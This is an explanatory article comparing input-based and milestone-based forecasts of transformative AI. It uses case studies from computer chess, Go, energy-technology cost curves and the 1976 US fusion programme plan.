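# Forecasting Transformative AI from Resource Inputs and from Capability Milestones

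## The two kinds of forecast and how they are scored

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Published estimates of when it will arrive run from the next few years to the next century. Forecasters use two broad methods. In an input-based forecast, they project the resource inputs to AI development (investment, computing power and researcher time) and estimate when these will reach the amount they think necessary. In a milestone-based forecast, they pick capability milestones, such as winning a contest, passing a level on a benchmark (a standardised test for AI systems) or replacing a kind of worker, and estimate when AI will reach them, either by judgement or by extending a trend in measured performance.

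### The target

Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" in a 2016 post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Besides the rough definition, he gave a more detailed one. An AI system would meet it by doing, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing the technology behind such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology would count too, if it became the main driver of the change. A system could speed up a few important sciences, remain poor at much else, and still be transformative. Its impact would have to be very large, though. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most newcomers misread the definition,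 because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something far smaller.

Other forecasters predict AI's abilities rather than its effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) has had two quite different meanings. In the survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2014), it meant a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), it meant machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

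Changing the event being forecast can move the date by decades. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. The survey also asked about "full automation of labour", which applies the same test of better and cheaper to occupations instead of tasks, and the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two events should fall close together, and Grace and colleagues could not say for certain why the answers were 69 years apart. Respondents to the first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also put full automation much later than HLMI. The form of the question matters too. Researchers asked for the probability of HLMI by a given year put the 50% point 34 years away, while those asked for the year when HLMI would reach a given probability put it 17 years away.

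Smaller changes to the question also shift the forecast. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences when AI could automate 90% of the tasks that humans do for pay. The median answer was an even chance within 25 years. For 99% of tasks, it was an even chance within 50 years.

Forecasters disagree partly because they have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, when it is deployed in common products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. Productivity gains from electricity across American manufacturing came two to four decades after its first adoption. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

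### From money to economic effects

Every forecast of this kind uses a shortened version of the same causal chain. Money buys chips, which supply compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train or run an AI system. Researchers also find better methods, which lead to algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. It produces capability, which has economic effects once people put it to use.

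An input-based forecaster follows the early links closely, then uses a single assumed number to get from effective compute to capability. A milestone-based forecaster tracks capability directly and mostly ignores the inputs that produce it. Neither usually says much about the last link, from capability to effects. Sarma and colleagues observe that most methods forecast when a capability will be demonstrated, although transformative AI is defined by its effects. The chain also loops back, because AI revenue pays for more chips and AI that helps with research speeds up algorithmic progress.

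### The input-based rule

Let C(t) be the compute that goes into the largest training runs in year t. Let A(t) be the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year, so that A = 1 in the base year and A = 10 once the same performance takes a tenth of the compute. Effective compute is then

E(t) = C(t) × A(t)

and the forecast date is the first t at which E(t) reaches E\*, the compute requirement, which is the amount of effective compute that the forecaster assumes to be enough. If C grows by a factor c each year and A by a factor a, the wait from today's level E₀ is

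log(E\*/E₀) / log(c × a) years.

Sarma and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If it grows fourfold a year and, for the sake of example, algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a requirement a million times today's level would be met in 5.6 years. If that requirement, E\*, is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by only 0.9 years. If effective compute instead doubles each year, the same million-fold gap takes 20 years to close, and a tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 years. An error in E\* therefore matters more when inputs grow more slowly.

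E\* is a guess, because nobody can measure the compute requirement of a system that does not exist. Forecasters most often base it on the human brain, as in Open Philanthropy's 2020 Biological Anchors report. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters assume but have not shown that matching the brain's compute would produce AGI.

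Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, makes a forecast without a known E\*. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ FLOP over the billion seconds to age 30. The largest training runs had passed that figure about two years before he wrote, without producing human-level AI. He concluded that the missing piece was the learning algorithm, and asked how much computation it might take to find a good enough one. His lower bound was the compute the field had already used, at most about 10³⁰ FLOP. His upper bound, 10⁴⁵, was a physical limit on the useful computation that evolution could have done. He spread his probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. Cumulative compute should grow about a thousandfold by 2030, or three of the fifteen orders of magnitude, which gives about a 20% chance of success by then. He halved that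 for the risk that the model is wrong, but also thought the result too low, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The forecast depends heavily on where the bounds are set.

Scaling laws, which Kaplan and colleagues documented in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues refined in 2022, make the link from compute to capability look regular enough to project. They describe how a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls as a power of the compute used in training: L is proportional to C^(−b), for some small constant b. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. The pattern has held over several orders of magnitude, which supports the claim that more compute will keep helping. But scaling laws do not give a value for E\*, because nobody has a formula that turns a given loss into an ability to run a laboratory or a company.

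### The milestone-based rule

The simplest form of the milestone rule is a list of milestones with a date for each. Grace and colleagues, for instance, asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible for AI, including folding laundry and coding a payment website from scratch. If there is a numerical measure of progress, a forecaster can extend its trend instead. A measure that stands at M₀ and doubles every d years reaches a chosen level M\* after d × log₂(M\*/M₀) years. For example, a measure that doubles every six months takes three years to rise 64-fold. The evaluation group METR tracks the best-known such measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI can complete.

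M\* plays much the same role as E\* in the other rule, and it often depends just as much on judgment, because someone must decide what score counts as reaching the target. The forecaster must also assume that the milestones lead to the target. AI systems can pass every item on a list and still be far from the target if the list leaves out something hard, and they can also reach the target by a route that nobody listed.

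Erdil thinks the omissions usually make forecasters too conservative. He grants that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with some competence, but his complaint concerns tasks that it cannot do at all. A table that Andrew Ng published in 2016, on what AI could and could not do, has no entry for programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images, all of them central by 2025. Erdil makes the same objection to Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by 0.7% over ten years. As Erdil reconstructs it, language models could automate about 20% of American tasks by wages, about 23% of those were worth automating, and automation would raise productivity on them by about 17.6%. Multiplying these figures gives 0.8%. He finds the calculation reasonable for AI slightly better than that of 2024, but misleading as a ten-year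 forecast because it holds the list of tasks fixed.

His alternative also has a weakness, because it rests on a range that spans fifteen orders of magnitude. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, combines the two rules. The group projects effective compute as an input-based forecaster would, but sets the requirement by extending METR's trend instead of using the brain as a reference.

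### Scores

The simplest score is the error in years. A forecast of 2030 for an event that happened in 2026 was four years too late. The error should be reported with the lead time, because a four-year miss is worse for a forecast made five years ahead than for one made forty years ahead.

For an input or a trend, the error in the growth rate is more informative than the error in the level, and it is available sooner. Suppose a forecaster expects threefold growth a year and actual growth is fourfold. The actual value will be about 1.33 times the forecast after one year and 4.2 times the forecast after five.

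Probability forecasts need other tests. One is calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much about the events. If half the events in a set occur, someone who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely.

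The Brier score covers both. It is the average of (p − o)² over all the questions, where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The example below scores two imaginary forecasters on three questions.

| Event | Outcome | Ann's forecast | Ann's squared error | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | happened | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
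| 2 | happened | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 3 | did not happen | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Average | | | 0.097 | | 0.272 |

Ben was closer on two of the three questions, but one confident miss left him with a worse score than a constant answer of 50%, which always scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes the chance is q gets the best expected score by stating q. The outcomes of questions about AI tend to be correlated. If progress in general is fast, most forecasts of slow progress fail at once, so twenty questions may amount to only a few independent tests.

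### What has no score yet

Forecasts of transformative AI itself can't be scored this way yet, because it has not happened. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about AGI, where forecasters have no track record to check. For now, only forecasts that were too early can be shown to be wrong. A forecast of human-level AI by 2010 has already failed, while a forecast of 2100 can't be checked yet. The known failures will therefore lean towards early dates, whether or not early forecasters are less accurate. A single event also provides little evidence about whether a probability was right. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036. If it has not arrived by then, a forecast of exactly 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01, barely different from the score for a 1% forecast.

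The vagueness of the target adds to the difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. It defines AGI in detail, including a cap on running costs at five times the price of human labour, but the question still resolves by vote, when more than half the panel agrees that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it does happen, expected it in 2050.

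The parts of a forecast and its nearer predictions can be scored sooner. The same panel also predicted how long a software task AI would complete at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened in April, and one model had reached 3.1 hours before it closed in May. Parts of input-based forecasts can be checked the same way. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-based model pointed to AGI in 2040, but its growth rates can already be checked. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than he had assumed, according to the AI Futures Project, and with the newer data his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

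Recent scoring of such near-term predictions has mostly found that AI progressed faster than forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached this conclusion after reviewing 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Errors can also differ between measures. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmark scores but too low on revenue growth.

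It is less clear how well near-term accuracy predicts accuracy about distant dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups had done about equally well. A likely reason is that they disagree mainly about what follows once benchmark scores are high, which a year of benchmark results does not test.

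## Computer chess and Go

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, resigned the last game of his match against IBM's computer Deep Blue on 11 May 1997. People had been forecasting a computer's victory over the world champion for forty years. Some relied on judgement and others on the speed of chess machines, so both kinds of forecast can be checked against the same date.

### Forecasts by judgement

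Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in a 1957 lecture that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. They pointed out that one computer was designing small electric motors, another played a fair game of checkers, several could play chess at a basic level, and research was moving fast (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). Examples like these are evidence of progress, but they don't measure how much more is needed to reach a milestone.

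According to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), programmers could not get a computer to follow the rules of chess until 1958, and it took another eight years for a program to play as well as an average tournament player. Simon and Newell's forecast for computer chess was thirty years too early.

In 1968, John McCarthy, an AI professor at Stanford, predicted that a program would beat David Levy, a chess International Master (one title below grandmaster), within ten years. Levy bet that none would, and he won the bet in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7 (Computer History Museum, *Levy's Bet*). Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* lists a 1989 match in which the machine Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0. McCarthy's prediction was about eleven years too early, even though beating Levy was an easier milestone than beating the world champion.

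By the 1980s many experts instead underestimated how quickly computer chess would improve. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes a 1984 panel that could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. In January 1988 a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

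### From search speed to rating

The input method needs a measure of strength, and the Elo rating is a good one for chess. A player rated x points above an opponent is expected to score a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−x/400)) of the game points, which is about 76% for a 200-point lead.

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up the value of the pieces and features such as king safety. It then picks the move that leads to the best score if both sides play well. A ply is one move by one side. A typical position allows about 38 moves, so each extra ply would multiply the work by 38. Alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it, cuts this factor to about six. A machine S times faster can therefore search log S / log 6 ply deeper.

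Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured how search depth affects a chess program's rating. He and Joe Condon had built Belle, a special-purpose chess computer that by 1980 examined 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Thompson had Belle play twenty-game matches against itself, with one copy searching a ply deeper than the other. The three-ply copy scored four points out of twenty against the four-ply copy, a gap of about 240 points by the Elo formula. Regan reports that the gain averaged around 200 points a ply over single-digit depths, but in a follow-up experiment with Condon it shrank beyond seven ply. Thompson later recalled estimating, in the early 1980s, that a search of 12 or 13 ply would put a machine in contention for the world title.

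Putting the two links together gives

rating gain = 200 × log S / log 6

so a doubling of speed is worth about 77 points. One weakness is that Belle was playing Belle. A program can learn to beat its own shallower copy without gaining as much against people, who notice different mistakes.

In 1990, Hsu and colleagues, who had built Deep Thought as students at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the rule to a successor they planned to build at IBM. Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions a second and had recently performed at a rating just above 2600. The successor would search a billion positions a second, a 1,333-fold increase that, under the rule, would add four ply and 800 points. They projected a rating of 3400, which was 500 points above Kasparov's record, and thought the machine might beat him as soon as 1992.

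Matching Kasparov would have taken much less than this. He was rated about 300 points above Deep Thought, a gap equivalent to about 1.5 ply of search. Searching 1.5 ply deeper requires a machine 6^1.5 ≈ 15 times as fast, which would search 11 million positions a second. That is about four doublings, so if computing power doubles every one to two years, a forecast made in 1990 would give a date between 1994 and 1998.

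### Deep Blue against the projection

The actual date falls inside that range, but the machine that won was far faster than the rule required. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the machine averaged 126 million positions a second in the 1997 match. The table applies the 1990 rule to that speed.

| | Projected by Hsu and colleagues | Deep Blue, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions per second | 1 billion | 126 million |
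| Speed-up over Deep Thought | 1,333-fold | 168-fold |
| Extra ply, at a factor of six | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Extra rating, at 200 points a ply | 800 | 570 |
| Implied rating, from 2600 | 3400 | 3170 |
| Performance against Kasparov | | about 2875 |

Some of the shortfall came from hardware. IBM did not receive the first new chess chips until September 1995. The 480 chips in the 1997 machine could in theory search about a billion positions a second together, as planned, but Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, puts the sustained speed at about a fifth of that. An ordinary three-minute search reached 12.2 ply on average, compared with the 14 or 15 the team had projected, though Deep Blue searched forcing lines much further.

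The rest came from the link between depth and rating. Deep Blue performed about 275 points above Deep Thought, not the 570 the rule implied, so each extra ply brought fewer than 100 points. This comparison is rough. Hsu warned against taking the 2875 seriously because it rests on six games, and the American scale used for Deep Thought does not exactly match the international one. But Deep Blue also had a much better evaluation function, so the gain from speed alone was probably even smaller.

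The rule looks better over a longer period. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) charts computer chess from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences that machines could explore rose ten-millionfold. If each extra ply multiplies the number of sequences by six, that increase equals nine ply, or about 210 rating points per ply. Better scoring and stored openings account for some of the rise, so the agreement with Thompson's figure is partly luck.

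In 1990, Hans Berliner, who led a rival chess project at Carnegie Mellon, concluded from his own self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Regan judges that Deep Blue landed between Berliner's forecast and Hsu's. The French commentator Pierre Nolot also objected, in remarks that Alliot (1990) translated for an online chess group in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*. Nolot pointed out that a machine rated 3400 would lose at most a game or two in 25 against Kasparov, and asked why its designers predicted only a serious challenge. Hsu replied that the 3400 figure was a simple-minded extrapolation and that the team had its reservations.

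The extrapolation left out factors other than search speed. In February 1996 Kasparov beat an earlier Deep Blue 4–2, although it searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, several times the speed that the 1990 rule required. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov then found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. For the rematch the team more than doubled the number of chips, but they spent most of their time on the evaluation function, which grew from around 6,400 features to over 8,000. In *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (1997), Simon, who had made the 1957 forecast, and Seirawan estimated that the extra speed added only a fraction of a ply, and credited most of the improvement to chess knowledge.

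The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted the date more accurately than the machine's builders did. In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he forecast a computer champion for 1998, one year later than it happened. He explained in the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) that he had worked out how many moves ahead a champion-level machine must look, then estimated when special-purpose computers would be fast enough. Hsu's team made much the same calculation but took its date from the schedule of a single project, whereas a trend across many machines already includes the usual delays. Kurzweil also used trends in computing power to forecast human-level AI, for which nobody had measurements like Thompson's.

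In chess, the input-based forecasts missed by one to five years, and the early judgements by eleven and thirty. This comparison somewhat overstates the input method's advantage. In 1990 a machine was already playing at grandmaster level and the world champion's defeat was seven years away, whereas Simon and Newell made their forecast forty years before it. They also could not have used Thompson's method, because in 1957 no program was good enough to measure.

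### Go

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, and for decades faster computers did little to improve Go programs. Part of the reason is the number of possible games. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) puts Go's search space at more than a googol (10¹⁰⁰) times that of chess. A position typically allows about 250 moves, and even with ideal pruning, each additional ply (one player's move) multiplies the search by about 16. A thousandfold gain in speed therefore adds only 2.5 ply in Go, compared with 3.9 in chess.

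The evaluation function was a bigger obstacle. Counting the pieces in a chess position gives a fair idea of who is ahead. In Go every stone is alike, and a group of stones can be lost long before it comes off the board. Strong players could see this, but nobody could write a quick formula for it, so searching deeper mostly meant reaching more positions that the program could not judge.

Forecasts for Go were mostly guesses and varied widely. After Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that Go might take a hundred years or longer. Hsu wrote in 1999 that Go might stay well beyond computers in the near future, but his *Cracking Go* (2007) forecast a champion-level machine within ten years, using the brute-force search that had worked in chess. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* replied that Monte Carlo search was the promising direction. Hsu was right about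 the date, but Numenware was closer on the method.

Monte Carlo tree search needs no handwritten evaluation function. The program plays many quick, partly random games from a position to the end, uses the share of wins to estimate how good the position is, and spends more of its time on the moves that are doing well. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the method brought programs that had struggled against amateurs close to the best professionals on a small 9×9 board, and let them give seasoned players a decent game on the full 19×19 board. In IEEE Spectrum (2014), the developers of the program Fuego described a 2009 game in which it put the Go master Chou in serious trouble, though it had been given only the rules.

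Extra speed now helped because it allowed more of these trial games. On the full board, the best programs gained roughly one amateur rank a year, a trend that forecasters could extend. A rank corresponds to about one stone of head start. As late as 2014, the program Crazy Stone needed four stones to beat a strong professional, so at one stone a year it would have drawn level around 2018. Google wrote in January 2016 that experts had expected a win over an elite professional to be at least ten years away. That March, AlphaGo, from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. The win came about two years ahead of the trend and eight or more years ahead of the experts' forecast.

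Most of that jump came from new algorithms. AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo search and added two neural networks, trained on human games and then on games against itself. One suggested moves and the other estimated who was winning, which gave AlphaGo the judgement that earlier programs lacked. In DeepMind's tests before the match, AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other leading programs. A version with more than twenty times as many processors won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, a gap of only about 210 Elo points. Hardware mattered more in training, since networks of that size would have been impractical to train without the graphics chips of the 2010s.

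Better software also changed how much chess programs gained from faster hardware after 1997. Regan describes newer programs that search unpromising moves less deeply, so searching one ply deeper multiplies the computation by less than two instead of six. Doubling the speed once added 0.4 of a ply and now adds a whole one. He also cites an experiment in which a current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times faster. Under the 1990 rule, that much extra speed should have been worth about 440 points. Input-based forecasts worked well in chess while programmers kept the same basic method and someone had measured how much a given gain in speed improved play. After programmers find a better method, forecasts based on the old measurements will predict milestones later than they happen.

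### What a computer champion would mean

Simon and Newell expected much more than a chess champion. They said machines would soon handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" (quoted in Conversable Economist). Chess seemed a natural sign of such broad ability because strong players are usually clever, and many people considered the game a test of intellect.

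Hsu and colleagues were more careful, observing in 1990 that a successful chess machine might persuade some people that thinking can be modelled and others that chess does not involve thinking. They wrote that their own machine "sees far but notices little, remembers everything but learns nothing". Deep Blue was much stronger, but most of its strength came from chips whose circuits generated chess moves and scored chess positions, so it could not have played checkers.

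Kurzweil's date for the match was almost exactly right, but a forecaster who had also used it as the date for general machine intelligence would have been wrong. The machine's builders expected their work to help with other particular problems. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues hoped that related techniques would advance network design, chemical modelling and even the analysis of language. In 1999 Hsu thought the skills behind Deep Blue could be used to master other games, and named shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, as a prime candidate.

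## Solar panels, batteries and nuclear fusion

Chess had only one measured curve and one date to check it against, but energy and industrial technologies have dozens of curves, some of them decades long. Researchers can therefore test a forecasting rule thousands of times. Most of these tests concern cost, such as the price of a solar panel per watt of capacity. Nuclear fusion has no product to price yet, and its planners made their projected dates depend on research budgets instead.

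### Two rules for falling costs

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls in a regular way with the number already built. Economists now apply Wright's law to many products:

cost = a × Q^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative production (the number of units made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If cost falls by 20% per doubling, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. After four doublings, when cumulative production has grown 16-fold, cost is 0.8⁴, or 41%, of its original level. The usual explanation is learning by doing, in which people find cheaper ways to make something as they make more of it.

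The rival rule needs only a calendar. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised Moore's law extends the idea to any technology whose unit cost falls by a steady percentage each year:

cost = c × e^(−mt)

where t is the time in years and c and m are constants. Wright's law resembles an input-based forecast, since progress depends on how much people have done. The generalised Moore's law is a plain extrapolation over time, like the trend lines of a milestone-based forecaster.

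The two rules often give the same forecast. If cumulative production doubles every three years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is the same as a fall of about 7% per year. The forecasts differ only when production growth speeds up or slows down. If subsidies made solar production grow faster, cost would fall faster under Wright's law but keep falling at the same rate under the generalised Moore's law.

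### Backtests on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran the first statistically rigorous comparison of these rules. They collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and industrial chemicals, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. To test each rule, they fitted it to a technology's data up to a past year, then forecast the cost in the later years for which they had figures. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the ratio between predicted and actual cost, so predicting twice the true cost counts as equally wrong as predicting half of it.

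Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the generalised Moore's law close behind. Goddard's rule, in which cost depends on the current year's production through economies of scale, did worse over short horizons. A rule that added annual production to Wright's law did worse over long horizons. Nordhaus's rule, which combined Wright's law with Moore's, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The remaining rules differed only slightly. Some technologies were much easier to forecast than others, and that variation was about ten times as large as the differences between rules.

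Errors grew at an increasing rate as the horizon lengthened, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 0.025 with each additional year. Using data up to 2009, the team forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five.

The near tie is the most useful result for anyone choosing between inputs and trends. Knowing how much manufacturers had produced improved forecasts very little over knowing only the date. Wright's law even had an advantage, because the backtest supplied the actual production by the target year, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. The rules nearly tied because production of almost every technology in the sample grew roughly exponentially, so the data contained few of the sudden changes that would separate them.

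A later backtest, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better. In the vast majority of cases, the two rules missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between an input-based and a time-based projection is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because if one is too optimistic, the other probably is too.

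### Honest error bars

A single line on a chart does not tell anyone how far to trust it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the range around a trend forecast should be. In their model the logarithm of cost falls by a fixed average amount each year, plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. A bad year for solar panels raises the whole later path instead of wearing off. If a forecaster estimates the trend from the last m years of data and projects it τ years ahead, the average squared error, measured in units of the yearly volatility, is

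(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term inside the bracket comes from the accumulating shocks, and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true trend. The τ²/m term comes from a slight error in the estimated trend, which adds to the forecast error every year. With five years of data and a 20-year horizon the formula gives 200, so the typical error is its square root, about 14 times one year's volatility. With 33 years of data it is about six times.

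Farmer and Lafond tested this on 6,391 forecasts, each based on only six yearly cost figures and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, mainly because years of fast or slow cost decline tended to cluster. The model matched the data well once it allowed for this. For solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year, the corrected model implies a median price of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, down from 82 cents in 2013, with a two-in-three chance of a price between about 5 and 42 cents. Farmer and Lafond put the chance of no fall at all by 2030 at roughly 5%.

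These results make trend forecasting look a little more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The 13 they dropped included nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They chose using each technology's whole record, including years that a forecaster in the past could not have seen, so the error bars apply to technologies already known to be getting cheaper. Even for these, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than the trend had implied at horizons beyond about 11 years.

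Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic, with about eight more percentage points of volatility for each extra ten points of yearly improvement. If AI follows the same pattern, the error bars on its trends should be wide, because its inputs grow several-fold a year.

### Experts against trends

Most forecasts of technology costs come from experts instead of formulas. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods for energy in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took the ranges of likely future costs that specialists had given in past surveys, called expert elicitations, and generated alternative forecasts with four trend models, some using cumulative deployment and some using time. They checked all of the forecasts against actual costs in 2019 for the six technologies that had enough data.

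For five of the six technologies, the trend models' median forecast was closer to the actual cost than the experts' median, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* by the climate research centre CMCC, a partner in one of the authors' institutes. The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did.

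For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both methods were higher than the actual 2019 cost, so progress was faster than the experts predicted and faster than the historical trend. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, as government policies and market forces advanced clean technologies together. They also warn against generalising, because no forecast covered more than ten years and the costs of energy technologies are correlated.

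Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond point out that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. People who forecast a technology often have a stake in it or share sources, and either can bias their forecasts up or down.

The most striking recent forecasting error was about battery prices. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that a database of 1,100 expert forecasts related to electric trucks implied that battery packs would cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. The paper recommends using Wright's law instead, since battery costs have fallen by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production. It projects a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050.

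That projection also shows how much Wright's law depends on a forecast of production. A fall from $100 to $27 takes four doublings at 28% each. Production has been growing by 60% a year, which would give four doublings in about six years, not 26. The 2050 figure only makes sense if production growth slows a great deal. A forecaster who has the learning rate exactly right can still miss the date by decades if the production forecast is wrong.

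Cost projections also depend on what each learning curve covers. *The structure of technological learning* applies learning curves to electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen. With the same learning rate, the projected costs differ substantially depending on whether one curve covers every design, region and part of the plant or each has its own curve.

For technologies too new to have a learning curve, experts may still be useful if researchers ask them about the technology's features instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to rate a design's complexity and how much each installation needs customising, then matched those ratings to the learning rates of existing technologies with similar features. In a backtest on onshore wind, solar panels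 and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

This is only partial evidence for input-based forecasts, because cumulative production is not research spending. Nagy and colleagues describe it as a stand-in for the effort that has gone into a technology, but a factory can make millions of identical panels with little research. Falling prices may also cause production to grow, since cheaper panels sell more. And Wright's law applies to products that already work. Solar cells powered a satellite in 1958, and later forecasts were about how cheap they would become. Forecasters of transformative AI want to know when something that doesn't exist yet will first work, which is much closer to the question fusion planners faced.

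### The 1976 fusion plan

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. A reactor must hold its fuel at around 100 million degrees for long enough that the reactions release more energy than the heating uses. The most advanced design in the 1970s was the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that confines the hot fuel with magnetic fields.

The US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) ran the American fusion programme, and Congress and the White House decided how much money it got. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) therefore sets out five funding paths, called Logics, each with its own date for a demonstration reactor, a power plant that would lead directly to commercial ones.

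| Path | How the money arrives | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 until it starts (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | |
| Logic II | Moderate growth; new projects wait for funds | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | New projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Limited funds are a secondary concern | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
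| Logic V | All reasonable requests met at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic II was slower than Logic III or IV but would have cost more in total, because it would have needed staff and operations for more years. Dates in the plan depend mainly on how quickly the money comes, and much less on the total amount.

Fusion timelines also depend on physics. With Logic III funding, ERDA expected a tokamak demonstration reactor in 1995 if the experiments went well and in 2005 if they went badly. Faster paths could add risk, since engineers would commit to the next machine before learning everything from the last one, but larger budgets could reduce it. ERDA said it could not calculate the net effect, and it described the plan as "not a roadmap to be followed blindly".

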